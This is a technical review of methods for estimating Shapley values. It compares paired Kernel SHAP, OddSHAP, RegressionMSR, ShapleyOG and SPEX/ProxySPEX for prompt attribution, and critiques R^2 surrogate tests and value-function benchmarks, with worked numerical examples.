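Mayer and Wüthrich, in *Shapley Values*, proved in 2025 that paired Kernel SHAP is exact when no interaction involves more than two features. To see why, let $z_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 otherwise. An interaction that adds $a$ when features 1 and 2 are both present contributes $a z_1 z_2$, and its odd part is

$$\frac{a}{2}\bigl[z_1z_2-(1-z_1)(1-z_2)\bigr]=\frac{a}{2}(z_1+z_2-1).$$

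The product has disappeared, leaving a fixed amount of $a/2$ for each feature. Kernel SHAP's surrogate can fit this amount perfectly, and it is also each feature's Shapley share. With ten features, nine suitable pairs plus the empty and full coalitions are enough, which takes 20 evaluations instead of 1,024.

Permutation SHAP has a similar property, which SHAP's documentation had stated without proof. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that a single feature order and its reverse give the exact values.

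An interaction among three features doesn't simplify in this way. The shortcut that Kelodjou and colleagues tested uses only the smallest perturbations, which already form complementary pairs. It still gave the unused postcode an attribution of −0.125, because the lender's points depended on three checks at once.

Mayer and Wüthrich also prove that, in large samples, pairing never increases the variance. However, they compare a number of pairs with the same number of single coalitions, so the paired version uses twice as many evaluations. Their formulas also allow a comparison at equal cost. Let $V_{\text{odd}}$ and $V_{\text{even}}$ be the variances that the odd and even parts of the surrogate's misfit contribute per random coalition. With $m$ evaluations, the variance of an attribution is about

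$$\frac{2V_{\text{odd}}}{m}\ \text{with pairs},\qquad \frac{V_{\text{odd}}+V_{\text{even}}}{m}\ \text{without}.$$

Pairing therefore helps only if the even part contributes more variance than the odd part. It can hurt if the misfit is mostly odd, because the second coalition in each pair then adds little new information.

Whether to pair coalitions or feature orders depends on the model. In a ten-feature test by Mayer and Wüthrich, paired Kernel SHAP was more accurate than permutation SHAP for the same number of evaluations. Permutation SHAP has an advantage when the features fall into groups that don't interact with one another. In a five-feature example, the first two features interacted only with each other. One feature order and its reverse gave the exact values for both, −0.8153 and −0.1830, while paired Kernel SHAP gave the first feature −0.8593 after 100 random pairs. But the same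 two orders were much less accurate for the other three features, giving one of them 1.48 instead of 0.60.

Five features form only 15 complementary pairs of coalitions, not counting the empty and full coalitions, so 100 draws would usually include them all. Most of Kernel SHAP's error in that example probably came from drawing some pairs more often than others, and pairing doesn't prevent this.

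*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) instead adds interactions to the surrogate. The surrogate has a coefficient for each feature and for selected groups of features, and a group's coefficient is added only when all its members are present. To get the Shapley values, the method divides each group's coefficient equally among its members and adds each share to the member's own coefficient. In the product example, the coefficients are 0 for $x_1$, 1.5 for $x_2$ and 4.5 for the pair, so the Shapley values are 0 + 2.25 = 2.25 for $x_1$ and 1.5 + 2.25 = 3.75 for $x_2$.

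Adding two-feature terms made the estimates more accurate when coalitions were unpaired, but made no difference when they were paired. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that paired Kernel SHAP gives exactly the same attributions as the paired surrogate with two-feature terms, for any value function, if the sample is large enough to fit both. Kernel SHAP has far fewer coefficients to fit, so it needs far fewer coalitions.

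They saw the same pattern one step up, where four-feature terms added nothing to a paired surrogate that already had three-feature terms. They conjectured that this holds for every odd order. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* proves the conjecture. Suppose the surrogate's error on a coalition is $e+o$, where $e$ is the even part and $o$ the odd part. Its error on the complement is then $e-o$, and

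$$(e+o)^2+(e-o)^2=2e^2+2o^2.$$

The odd and even parts no longer appear in the same term, so a paired regression fits them separately. Raising the surrogate's order from three to four adds only even functions, so the odd fit and the attributions do not change.

The useful way to improve the surrogate is therefore to go from one-feature to three-feature terms, but three-feature terms quickly become too numerous. With 101 features, there are 166,650 groups of three. In tests on 15 games, three-feature terms gave the lowest errors on several datasets with up to 30 features. For games with 60 or more features, Fumagalli and colleagues could include only a few of these terms, and the gains were modest.

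### How OddSHAP chooses its terms

OddSHAP, the method that *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* introduces, looks for the few interactions that matter and fits only their odd parts. The terms in PolySHAP's surrogate mix odd and even parts, so OddSHAP uses Fourier terms instead:

$$\chi_T(S)=(-1)^{|S\cap T|}.$$

The function $\chi_T$ is 1 if the coalition contains an even number of the features in group $T$, and −1 if it contains an odd number. If $T$ has an odd number of features, swapping the coalition for its complement flips the sign, so the term is odd. Otherwise it is even. For example, the 0-1-1-0 game is $\frac12-\frac12\chi_{\{1,2\}}$, which has no odd terms.

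The method works in two stages:

1. Test a paired sample of coalitions and fit boosted trees to the results. Extract the odd Fourier terms with the largest coefficients, using a technique developed for sparse surrogates of language models.
2. Fit a weighted regression to the odd part of $v$, using a term for each single feature and the interactions from stage 1. Calculate the attributions from its coefficients.

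The regression has one term for every ten evaluations. With 60 features and 5,521 evaluations, that allows 60 single-feature terms and 493 interactions, out of a much larger set that includes 34,220 possible three-feature interactions. The regression needs only one row per coalition-complement pair, because the complement's odd part is the coalition's with the opposite sign.

If the trees miss an important interaction, the estimate is less accurate, but more evaluations will still correct it. With every coalition included, the regression gives the exact Shapley values whichever interactions it contains, as long as it has all the single-feature terms. This is because fitting the larger surrogate and then fitting Kernel SHAP's additive surrogate to it gives the same coefficients as fitting the additive surrogate directly, and those coefficients are the exact Shapley values.

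Reading the attributions straight from the trees offers no such assurance. Suppose we fit a tree with only one split to all four coalitions of the product game. It splits on $x_2$, predicting 0 when $x_2$ is absent and 3.75, the average of 1.5 and 6, when it is present. The tree's own Shapley values are (0, 3.75), so $x_1$ gets 0 instead of 2.25. More sampling cannot help, because the tree was already fitted to every coalition. A second split would fix the problem here, but with dozens of features, a tree model of practical size usually won't fit every coalition exactly.

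Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, keep the trees and correct them. Their method, RegressionMSR, uses the fact that Shapley values add up across games. If $g$ is the fitted surrogate, then

$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(g)+\phi_i(v-g).$$

The software calculates the first term exactly from the trees and estimates the second from the gaps between $v$ and $g$ on the sampled coalitions. In the example, the gaps are 0, 0, −2.25 and 2.25. Adding their Shapley values, (2.25, 0), to the first term gives the correct total, (2.25, 3.75).

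The correction is less reliable if the same coalitions are used to fit the trees and measure the gaps, because trees fit their own training data too closely. Witter and colleagues therefore split the sample into ten parts, fit trees to nine of them, and use the gaps on the tenth to correct those trees, which makes the estimate unbiased. Skipping the split made the calculation 2.6 to 9.9 times faster, but the error was typically 1.8 times as large.

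### Eight games with about 100 evaluations per feature

The main benchmark in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* covers eight games, each with 30 explained predictions. DistilBERT predicts the sentiment of film reviews from 14 pieces of text, and ViT16 classifies images cut into 16 patches. The other six games explain boosted-tree models. The table gives the mean squared error of the attributions in millionths. The models' outputs have different scales, so the errors are comparable only within a row.

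| Game | Features | Evaluations | Leverage SHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 14 | 1,440 | 77 | 31 | 46 | RegressionMSR |
| Estate | 15 | 1,722 | 340 | 13 | 0.51 | PolySHAP, 0.32 |
| ViT16 | 16 | 1,705 | 35 | 10 | 13 | RegressionMSR |
| Cancer | 30 | 2,281 | 32 | 300 | 4.2 | FFD-RD, 0.64 |
| IL60 (synthetic) | 60 | 5,521 | 26 | 9.7 | 1.6 | OddSHAP |
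| CG60 (synthetic) | 60 | 5,521 | 25 | 76 | 6.2 | OddSHAP |
| NHANES (health) | 79 | 5,864 | 620 | 240 | 58 | OddSHAP |
| Crime | 101 | 11,126 | 750,000 | 560,000 | 130,000 | OddSHAP |

OddSHAP had the best average rank, 1.50, followed by RegressionMSR with 2.62. Leverage SHAP and PolySHAP with three-feature terms both averaged 3.25, though PolySHAP has results for only four of the games. Trees without a correction averaged 5.00, and their error on DistilBERT was 12 times that of RegressionMSR.

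OddSHAP came first in only half of the games, but it came second in all the others, which explains its average. Its advantage is clearest in the four games with 60 or more features, where its error was between a twelfth and a quarter of RegressionMSR's. RegressionMSR did better on both neural networks, but its lead on ViT16 depends on comparing mean errors, and OddSHAP is slightly ahead there on median error.

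A tree surrogate does not necessarily suit a tree model. On Cancer, the model was made of boosted trees, but RegressionMSR, which uses a tree surrogate, had nine times the error of Leverage SHAP, which has no interaction terms.

FFD-RD, the most accurate method on Cancer, tests a fixed set of coalitions and assumes that no interaction involves five or more features. That assumption is nearly true of the tree models but not of the neural networks, and on DistilBERT FFD-RD's error was about 35 times OddSHAP's. FFD-RD also beat OddSHAP on the synthetic games at budgets that suited its design, but the ranking doesn't include those results. A user who knows that a model has only small interactions could do better with FFD-RD than with the method ranked first overall.

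Further tests with 10,000 evaluations support the explanation of why OddSHAP works. Using about 1,000 terms cut the error to a sixth of Leverage SHAP's or less, and to 1/62 on Cancer. Adding many more terms raised the error again because the regression began to fit noise. Unpaired sampling did worse than paired sampling in every game. It did worst when the regression contained only odd terms, because nothing then separated the even part of $v$ from the odd part. Pairing could in theory do harm, but it didn't in these games.

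The benchmark measures all these errors for a fixed value function. The six tree games use 50 background rows each, and the two neural networks use a fixed baseline for missing text or image patches. The exact values used for comparison come from the same rows or baseline, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the background was well chosen.

### Results with fewer evaluations

OddSHAP needs at least ten evaluations per feature for its regression. With fewer, it returns the trees' uncorrected attributions, which in the benchmark were about as accurate as those of RegressionMSR or Leverage SHAP.

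Witter and colleagues tested RegressionMSR on eight datasets with 40 evaluations per feature, measuring squared error relative to the size of the exact attributions. On average, its error was 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's and 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's. But with the smallest samples, RegressionMSR did worse than Kernel SHAP because its trees had too little training data.

A newer method, from *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026), uses small samples better by choosing each pair based on earlier results. It fits a Gaussian process to the odd part of $v$. This statistical model predicts the result for each untested pair and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The method then tests the pair that should most reduce the uncertainty about the attributions. Unlike leverage sampling, it can concentrate on the features that seem to matter.

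Rundel and colleagues compared it with other estimators on 15 games with 13 to 111 features, using budgets from 256 to 8,192 evaluations. OddSHAP, the strongest competitor, had an average rank of 2.0 to 2.6 across budgets, while their estimator stayed between 1.3 and 1.5 and sometimes needed only about half as many evaluations for the same accuracy. On Crime, it ranked first even with 256 evaluations, about 2.5 per feature. It did less well on some small games, with an average rank above 3 on a 13-feature model of forest fires, and they don't yet know which properties of a game cause this.

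Choosing the pairs takes time, up to about 15 minutes for 8,192 evaluations of the larger games. When each evaluation took 0.01 seconds, OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner than ShapleyOG. At 0.1 seconds or more per evaluation, ShapleyOG had the lower average error for the same total computing time.

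## Language models: testing a surrogate on coalitions it has not seen

Each film review in the OddSHAP benchmark has only 14 pieces of text, so researchers could check each estimate against exact Shapley values. Nobody can compute the exact values for a prompt of 100 words, so researchers often test the surrogate instead. They mask the prompt in new ways and check how well the surrogate predicts the model's output.

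### Turning a prompt into features

A feature of a prompt can be a word, a sentence or a whole retrieved document. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". To leave out "never", the software replaces it with a placeholder and keeps the other words in their positions. The sentiment score then changes from positive to negative.

The value function has to return a number. For a sentiment classifier, it can be the score for "positive". For a model that writes an answer, Kang and colleagues measure how probable the original answer remains when the prompt is masked. A high value means the model would still give the same answer, but it doesn't show whether that answer is correct. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) notes the same limit in common tests of attributions to retrieved text, which also rely on the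 likelihood of the response.

*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) measures the effect of 100 adjectives on language models. These adjectives form $2^{100}$ coalitions, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$. Testing them all would take 40 trillion years at a billion evaluations per second, so the paper uses Kernel SHAP.

Using larger features reduces the number of coalitions. *FinLLM-KG* (2026) explains a language model's sentiment score for a financial news article. It estimates the attributions of the article's sentences with Kernel SHAP, but calculates the attributions of four retrieved facts about the company exactly, because four facts have only 16 subsets. However, the attribution of a whole fact doesn't show which words in it mattered.

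### The placeholder as the background

In a prompt, the placeholder replaces absent features, so it acts as a single background row. Because no rows are sampled, the background adds no sampling error. But the explanation compares the prompt with a row of placeholders, so changing the masking method changes the target attribution.

Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for models that answer questions about images in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* They used Shapley values to score how strongly each answer followed what the model would have said from the text alone. A positive score suggests that the answer came from the text, and a negative score suggests that the image overrode it. They explained 100 answers from one model, using 1,000 coalitions for each, and removed features in six ways, including hiding them from the model's attention mechanism, replacing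 them with an average feature, and blacking out or blurring parts of the image.

The six methods ranked the 100 answers similarly, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 between attention masking and the others. The scores differed much more, and for wrong answers the average was +0.18 with attention masking but −0.15 with average features. A reader would conclude from the first average that the text had misled the model, and from the second that the image had. The correlations compare whole answers, so they don't show whether the methods ranked the words within a question in the same order.

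### How SPEX and ProxySPEX fit a surrogate

An additive surrogate can't represent "never fails", where two negative words together make a positive phrase. SPEX and ProxySPEX therefore include interactions. Both use the Fourier terms that OddSHAP uses, $\chi_T(S)=(-1)^{|S\cap T|}$, and look for a small collection $\mathcal K$ of word groups whose terms reproduce the output:

$$g(S)=\sum_{T\in\mathcal K}\hat F(T)\,\chi_T(S).$$

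SPEX finds the groups with a technique from telecommunications:

1. It chooses masks in a pattern that sorts all the possible terms into a few hundred bins. The outputs reveal the sum of the coefficients in each bin.
2. It repeats the measurements with slightly altered masks. If a bin contains one large term, its sign flips in a sequence that depends on which words the term involves.
3. It decodes this sequence with an error-correcting code, which tolerates some noise from the smaller terms.
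4. It subtracts the term from every bin that contains it, which may expose another, and continues until it finds no more.

The main experiments needed 21,504 evaluations for a prompt with 12 to 36 features and 43,008 for one with about 1,000 or more.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of model calls by about a factor of ten with *ProxySPEX*. They had noticed that when a group of words had a large coefficient, the smaller groups within it usually did too. Boosted trees learn such patterns well because they add one split at a time. ProxySPEX masks each word with a probability of one half, fits boosted trees to the outputs, and extracts the trees' largest Fourier terms, of which about 200 were usually enough. A final regression adjusts the coefficients if this improves the fit in cross-validation.

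Both papers give the formula for reading Shapley values from the surrogate:

$$\hat\phi_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\ |T|\ \text{odd}}\frac{\hat F(T)}{|T|}.$$

In the product example with both background rows, the coefficient for $x_1$ alone is −1.125, which gives the correct attribution of 2.25. The coefficient for the pair is 1.125, but the formula excludes it because the pair has an even number of features.

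### The held-out test and its results

To test a surrogate, both teams compare its predictions with the model's outputs on random masks. The score is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_S\,[g(S)-v(S)]^2}{\sum_S\,[v(S)-\bar v]^2},$$

where the sums run over the test masks and $\bar v$ is the average output. A perfect surrogate scores 1. One that always predicts the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Kang and colleagues used 10,000 test masks per prompt, and Butler and colleagues used 1,000.

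Kang and colleagues tested three tasks. In the first, DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, classified 160 film reviews by sentiment, with words as features. In the other two, a three-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions from HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the features were sentences. DROP questions require counting or arithmetic with facts in a passage, and the features were again words.

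The table compares SPEX with three additive methods. LIME fits a sparse linear surrogate that gives more weight to lightly masked prompts. Banzhaf values resemble Shapley values but give every coalition equal weight. The SHAP column shows results for Kernel SHAP.

| Task and number of features | SPEX | LIME | Banzhaf | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
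| Reviews, 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.44 | −5.29 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

SPEX also scored 1.00 on reviews of 8 to 15 words, but this barely tests it on unseen masks. A 14-word review has 16,384 coalitions, fewer than the 21,504 evaluations in the budget, so most of the test masks had probably already been used for fitting.

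Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and LASSO, a linear regression that sets small coefficients to zero. They used the same three tasks and added one that matches images with captions. They write in the main text that Llama models with eight billion parameters answered the questions, but they name the three-billion version in the appendix. They set the budget at 2, 4, 6 or 8 times $n\log_2 n$ evaluations, which is about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features. ProxySPEX fitted the outputs about 15 to 25 per cent better than LASSO on average, and its lead grew with the budget. SPEX matched LASSO only at the larger budgets. They left out SHAP because Kang and colleagues had found that its $R^2$ was below 0.

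Both teams also removed the features that each surrogate rated most influential and measured how much the output changed. Including interactions helped in this test too. With the largest budget, removing the features that ProxySPEX chose changed the output over 20 per cent more than removing those chosen by additive methods.

On HotpotQA, Kang and colleagues checked whether the strongest interactions involved the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than other interaction methods did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) argues that because the annotations are a flat list, they can confirm that SPEX found relevant sentences, but not that it found the right way of combining them.

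### Why exact Shapley values can fail the test

Kang and colleagues don't find SHAP's negative scores surprising, since Shapley values only have to add up to the full output and need not reproduce the outputs for partial coalitions. For example, the 0-1-1-0 game, which is purely even, has exact attributions of (0, 0), so an additive surrogate that starts from $v(\varnothing)=0$ predicts 0 for all four masks. Its squared errors add up to 2, and the squared deviations of the game's outputs from their average of 0.5 add up to 1, so $R^2 = 1 - 2/1 = -1$.

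Long prompts can produce much lower $R^2$ scores. An additive surrogate with Shapley values predicts $v(\varnothing)$ plus the attributions of the words present. Its predictions for any coalition and its complement add up to $v(\varnothing)+v(N)$, so its average over all masks is halfway between the outputs for the blank and full prompts. The model's average can differ. Suppose the model outputs 3 for a complete review and 0 for a blank one, but averages 2.5 when half the words are present, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The surrogate averages 1.5 on these masks, which is off by 1, so $R^2$ is at most $1-1^2/0.5^2=-3$, even if every attribution is exact.

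This may also explain why the scores tend to fall as reviews get longer. Removing a random half of a long review's words still leaves many informative ones, so the output probably varies less across samples and the same offset lowers the score more. Kernel SHAP's estimation error may also have contributed, and the test can't separate the two effects.

Adding a constant to the surrogate's predictions would remove the offset without changing any attribution. In the 0-1-1-0 game, a constant of 0.5 raises $R^2$ from −1 to 0. The comparison in the table also favours Banzhaf values, because they are the coefficients of the additive surrogate that best fits uniformly random masks. A low $R^2$ is good evidence that an additive explanation can't predict the output for masked prompts, but not that the Shapley values are wrong, so it was a weak reason to leave SHAP out of later comparisons.

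### How a high score can hide a wrong attribution

The opposite failure, a high score with wrong attributions, is more dangerous because the score looks reassuring. Let the model be $v=10z_1+0.1z_2$, where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 otherwise. The exact attributions are 10 and 0.1. The surrogate $10.2z_1-0.1z_2$ is off by 0.2 on two of the four masks and exact on the others, so its $R^2$ is 0.9992. Its attributions, 10.2 and $-0.1$, have the correct sum of 10.1, but the second has the wrong sign.

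The large feature accounts for nearly all the variance, so an error in the small one barely affects the score. Rank-based measures can be more sensitive. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* describes one called LDS, which measures how well attributions predict the relative effects of different removals. In this example, the rank correlation between the model's and the surrogate's outputs on the four masks is only 0.6.

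For reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, SPEX's surrogates had about 82 terms on average. Even if each term involved five different words, most words would appear in no term and would receive an attribution of exactly zero. Each omission may be harmless, but in a long prompt, hundreds of small effects in the same direction can add up to a large part of the output.

Butler and colleagues argue that a high $R^2$ implies accurate Fourier coefficients. This is true of the coefficients taken together, because the unexplained share of the variance over all masks is proportional to their total squared error. But a Shapley value adds up many coefficients, so small errors can accumulate. Shapley values also ignore terms of even order, so a surrogate that gains $R^2$ by adding two-word interactions may predict the model much better without improving its Shapley values.

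### Attribution errors measured directly

Researchers can compare attributions with exact values when a text is short or the model has a special structure. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) did this for text classifiers whose attributions can be calculated almost exactly. With 1,000 samples per text, Kernel SHAP's largest error on any feature was typically 10 to 43 per cent of the text's largest attribution, depending on the collection of texts. The study excluded long film reviews because they would have needed far more than 1,000 samples. These classifiers are not language models, but the result shows that a commonly used sample size can leave substantial errors even on fairly short texts.

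In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) compared estimates with exact values on many datasets, including the 14-piece film reviews. They point out that ProxySPEX returns the interactions of its surrogate, which may differ from the model's. Their method, ProxySHAP, also fits trees but can then correct the trees' estimates using the gaps between the trees' outputs and the model's, as RegressionMSR does. The correction reliably improved the attributions of single features. It sometimes made interaction estimates worse, especially for interactions among three or more features, because the correction estimated from the gaps was too noisy.

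For larger image-and-text models, they had no exact values and relied partly on a version of $R^2$ that divides by the sum of the squared outputs instead of the sum of their squared deviations from the average. If the outputs average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, a surrogate that always predicts 5 scores 0 by the usual formula and 0.96 by this one. Scores from the two formulas are therefore not comparable.

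*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) measures how well a surrogate predicts unseen coalitions separately from how accurate its attributions are. Its features are groups of training examples or examples placed in a prompt, and there are few enough to use every coalition as a reference. In a news-classification test, two other kinds of surrogate had lower attribution errors than the one the study proposes, across budgets and for all six versions of the language model. Measuring only prediction would not have revealed this.

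When exact values are unavailable, researchers often compare estimates from a small sample of coalitions with estimates from a large one. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues found that scores from 200 coalitions had a correlation of at least 0.994 with scores from 1,500. But each score combines the average attribution of the question's words with that of the image regions, and averaging cancels much of the error in individual attributions. The result therefore supports using 200 coalitions for the overall score, but it is little evidence that any single word's attribution has stabilized. The scores from 1,500 coalitions are also estimates from a sample, not exact values.

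### Random masks remove about half the prompt

Random masks also leave most coalition sizes untested. If each of 100 words has a 50 per cent chance of being kept, 96 per cent of masks keep between 40 and 60 words. Even among 10,000 masks, the fewest words kept will usually be about 30 and the most about 70. With 1,000 words, 95 per cent of masks keep between 47 and 53 per cent of the prompt.

Shapley values weight all coalition sizes equally, so coalitions of 40 to 60 other words carry only 21 per cent of the weight in a word's attribution. The other 79 per cent comes from sizes the test rarely or never includes.

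Suppose the word "not" adds 1 to the output when at least 80 of the other 99 words are present, and otherwise has no effect. It contributes at 20 of the 100 possible coalition sizes, so its exact attribution is 0.2. Fewer than one random mask in a billion keeps that many words. A surrogate fitted to random masks would give "not" an attribution of zero, and a test on random masks would not reveal the error.

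One extra evaluation, on the complete prompt, would reveal the problem because the surrogate's prediction would be too low by 1. Kernel SHAP always passes this check because its regression fixes the sum of the attributions. SPEX and ProxySPEX don't force their surrogates to match the full prompt, so the check can detect errors in them.

### Testing each coalition size

A better test would hold out coalitions of every size and report the fit for each. None of the studies above proposes it. It is an inference from the Shapley weights and the role of the odd part, and it could work as follows:

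1. Divide the coalition sizes into bands, such as ten bands for a prompt of 100 words.
2. Draw coalitions from each band that the fitting did not use, and test their complements too.
3. For each band, report the surrogate's typical error in the units of the output, both for $v(S)$ and for the difference $v(S)-v(\bar S)$.

The errors in $v(S)$ show whether the surrogate can predict the model, but the errors in the difference are more relevant to the attributions, which depend only on the odd part. In the 0-1-1-0 game, the model and the surrogate both give differences of zero, so the exact attributions pass. In the example with "not", the errors would appear in the bands above 80 words. Testing 40 coalitions in each of ten bands would take 400 evaluations, far fewer than the 10,000 that Kang and colleagues used for testing.

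This would still not catch the wrong sign in the example with 10 and 0.1, because the error is small compared with the output at every size. For a word that matters to the reader, it's better to test the word itself. This involves drawing a size from 0 to $n-1$ at random, drawing a random coalition of that size from the other words, and measuring the output with and without the word. In the example, adding the second feature always raises the model's output by 0.1, but the surrogate predicts a fall of 0.1. The average of many such differences estimates the word's Shapley value without a surrogate. A hundred differences take 200 evaluations, which is practical for a few words but not for every word in a long prompt.

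A surrogate may do worst in the bands with very few words, where the prompt is mostly placeholders and resembles nothing a user would type. Those outputs count as much towards the Shapley values as the outputs for nearly complete prompts. A reader who only wants to know how small edits would change the answer needs a different target, one that gives more weight to nearly complete prompts. Banzhaf values would not work, because they put nearly all their weight on prompts with about half the words missing.

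## Measuring the remaining error and finding its source

When two Shapley explanations of the same prediction differ, the cause may be the sampled coalitions, the values that fill the absent features, or the way the features are grouped. An experiment can separate these causes by changing one and holding the others fixed. *MotionBench-XAI* (Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane, 2026) did this for models that classify movement, heart signals and sound.

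### Giving every method the same coalitions

Papillon and colleagues used five synthetic datasets containing short sequences of three-dimensional positions for 5 or 17 joints. Two of the datasets are periodic, like a walking pattern. The researchers trained three types of neural network on each dataset to predict whether the first joint's average position is low, medium or high, and explained 200 sequences.

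They grouped the inputs by time window, by joint, or by cell (one joint during one window). With 12 groups or fewer, they used every coalition. With more, they drew one set of 1,024 or 2,048 coalitions for each dataset and grouping, and reused it for every way of filling in the hidden groups. For WindowSHAP and TimeSHAP, two existing tools for time series, they ran the tools' own code instead.

Papillon and colleagues say that differences between methods with the same grouping therefore can't come from the coalition sampling, which is true when the calculation includes every coalition. With a sample, sharing the coalitions removes differences caused by drawing different ones, but the same coalitions can still produce a larger error for one value function than for another. Suppose one way of filling in the absent features gives the values 0, 3, 3 and 6 for no features, $x_1$, $x_2$ and both,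 while another gives 0, 0, 1.5 and 6. If $\{x_1\}$ is the only sampled coalition besides the empty and full ones, Kernel SHAP returns (3, 3) for the first, which is exact. For the second it returns (0, 6) instead of (2.25, 3.75).

The table shows errors for two of the datasets. The error is 1 minus the correlation between the computed attributions and a target, so 0 is best. Each method's target matches its type of filling, marginal or conditional.

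| How hidden groups are filled | Skeleton: windows | Joints | Cells | Periodic skeleton: windows | Joints | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from other sequences (marginal) | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| VAEAC, a trained generator | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Flow matching, a trained generator | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Gaussian formula | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
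| True conditional distribution | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

Papillon and colleagues conclude that the grouping matters more than the filling. The periodic data support this for conditional filling, where VAEAC's error falls from 0.87 with windows to 0.22 with joints. But on the same data, grouping hardly changes the error of marginal filling. And on the ordinary skeleton data with windows, the error ranges from 0.16 to 0.41 depending on the filling.

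The correlation of 0.87 also makes the error look larger than it is. In periodic data, every window carries nearly the same information, so the correct conditional attributions are almost equal. The correlation then depends on how large their tiny differences are relative to the noise. An explanation that gave every window the same share would be close to right, but its correlation with the target would be undefined.

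The target can't be computed exactly with 68 cells, so Papillon and colleagues measured its error by recomputing it with new coalitions. On the skeleton data, two conditional targets computed from 8,192 coalitions each differed by 0.118 on the same scale, and two computed from 32,768 each differed by 0.026. For small errors, this scale is roughly proportional to the squared error, so using four times as many coalitions should cut the difference to about a quarter, as it did here. VAEAC and marginal filling differ by at most 0.005 on these cells, which is too little to rank them.

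Real recordings have no exact targets, so Papillon and colleagues used two removal tests on electrocardiograms, everyday sounds and recordings of people with Parkinson's disease walking. The first correlates the total attribution of the hidden groups with the fall in the prediction. The second removes groups from the highest attribution down and averages the fall. For one walking model explained by cells, filling hidden groups with zeros scored best on the first test (0.89) but below zero on the second. Neither test isolates the error, because each method is scored on its own filled-in inputs. When coalitions are sampled, the first test also reuses the coalitions the regression was fitted to, so it is not a held-out test.

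A more useful diagnostic is to test the generators themselves. Papillon and colleagues hid one group, had the generator reconstruct it, and correlated the result with the real values. They compared this correlation with two baselines: copying the most similar visible group, and running the generator with everything hidden. For electrocardiograms, the generators recovered a hidden lead (one of the 12 recorded signals) with a correlation of about 0.95, while both baselines scored about 0. For a hidden time window, the correlation was at most 0.10. The same generator can therefore be reliable for explanations by lead but useless for explanations by window. On the walking data, the generator scored at least 0.96, but so did copying, so the high score doesn't show that the generator uses the visible groups.

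### Averaging inputs or averaging outputs

The usual marginal value function averages the model's outputs, but Papillon and colleagues average the filled-in values and run the model once on the result. The two methods generally give different results, just as using separate background rows generally gives a different result from using their average row.

Suppose a model outputs the square of a joint's position, and the joint is equally often 1 unit to the left and 1 unit to the right of centre. The average output is 1, but the output at the average position is 0. If the joint is at 2 in the explained case, the prediction is 4, so the joint's attribution is 3 measured from the average output and 4 measured from the output at the average position.

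When the inputs are averaged, the number of draws affects the value being estimated as well as the precision of the estimate. The average of $r$ random positions has an expected square of $1/r$, so the expected base value is 1 with one draw, 0.2 with five, and close to 0 with many. Papillon and colleagues used five draws on the synthetic data and one on the real data, so the two sets of results come from somewhat different calculations.

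Their marginal target is the limit with many draws, which is an explanation with zeros as the background because the synthetic data are centred on zero. The 0.41 for marginal filling therefore measures how far five copied sequences are from a row of zeros. It does not show that marginal filling is inaccurate when the target is an average of outputs.

In the last line of the table, the calculation includes all 16 coalitions of the four windows and the fills come from the true distribution, so the error of 0.20 comes entirely from using only five draws. VAEAC has a lower error, 0.16, probably because its draws vary less.

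Using the wrong target can also look like estimation error. On another synthetic dataset, filling in absent features with zeros gave an error of 0.00 against that method's own target and 0.25 against the conditional target.

### Estimating the coalition error from one run

Recomputing an explanation with new coalitions, as in the benchmark, doubles the cost. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, showed how to estimate the coalition error within a single run. They divide the $n$ sampled coalitions into batches of $m$, compute separate attributions from each batch, and scale down the variance between batches:

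$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_n)\approx\frac{m}{n}\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_m).$$

Suppose a run uses 2,000 coalitions in ten batches of 200, and the batch attributions for income have a standard deviation of 0.03. The standard error for the whole run is $0.03\times\sqrt{200/2000}$, or 0.0095, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.019. Each batch must be large enough to determine all the coefficients. With paired sampling, both members of a pair should be in the same batch.

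Covert and Lee's convergence rule stops the run when the largest standard error is below a chosen fraction, such as 1 per cent, of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. If income has the largest standard error in the example and the attributions range from −0.10 to 0.30, the ratio is now 2.4 per cent. Because the variance falls in proportion to $1/n$, reaching 1 per cent takes about 5.6 times as many coalitions, or 11,250. In their tests, forecasts like this tended to be too high at first and became more accurate as the run continued.

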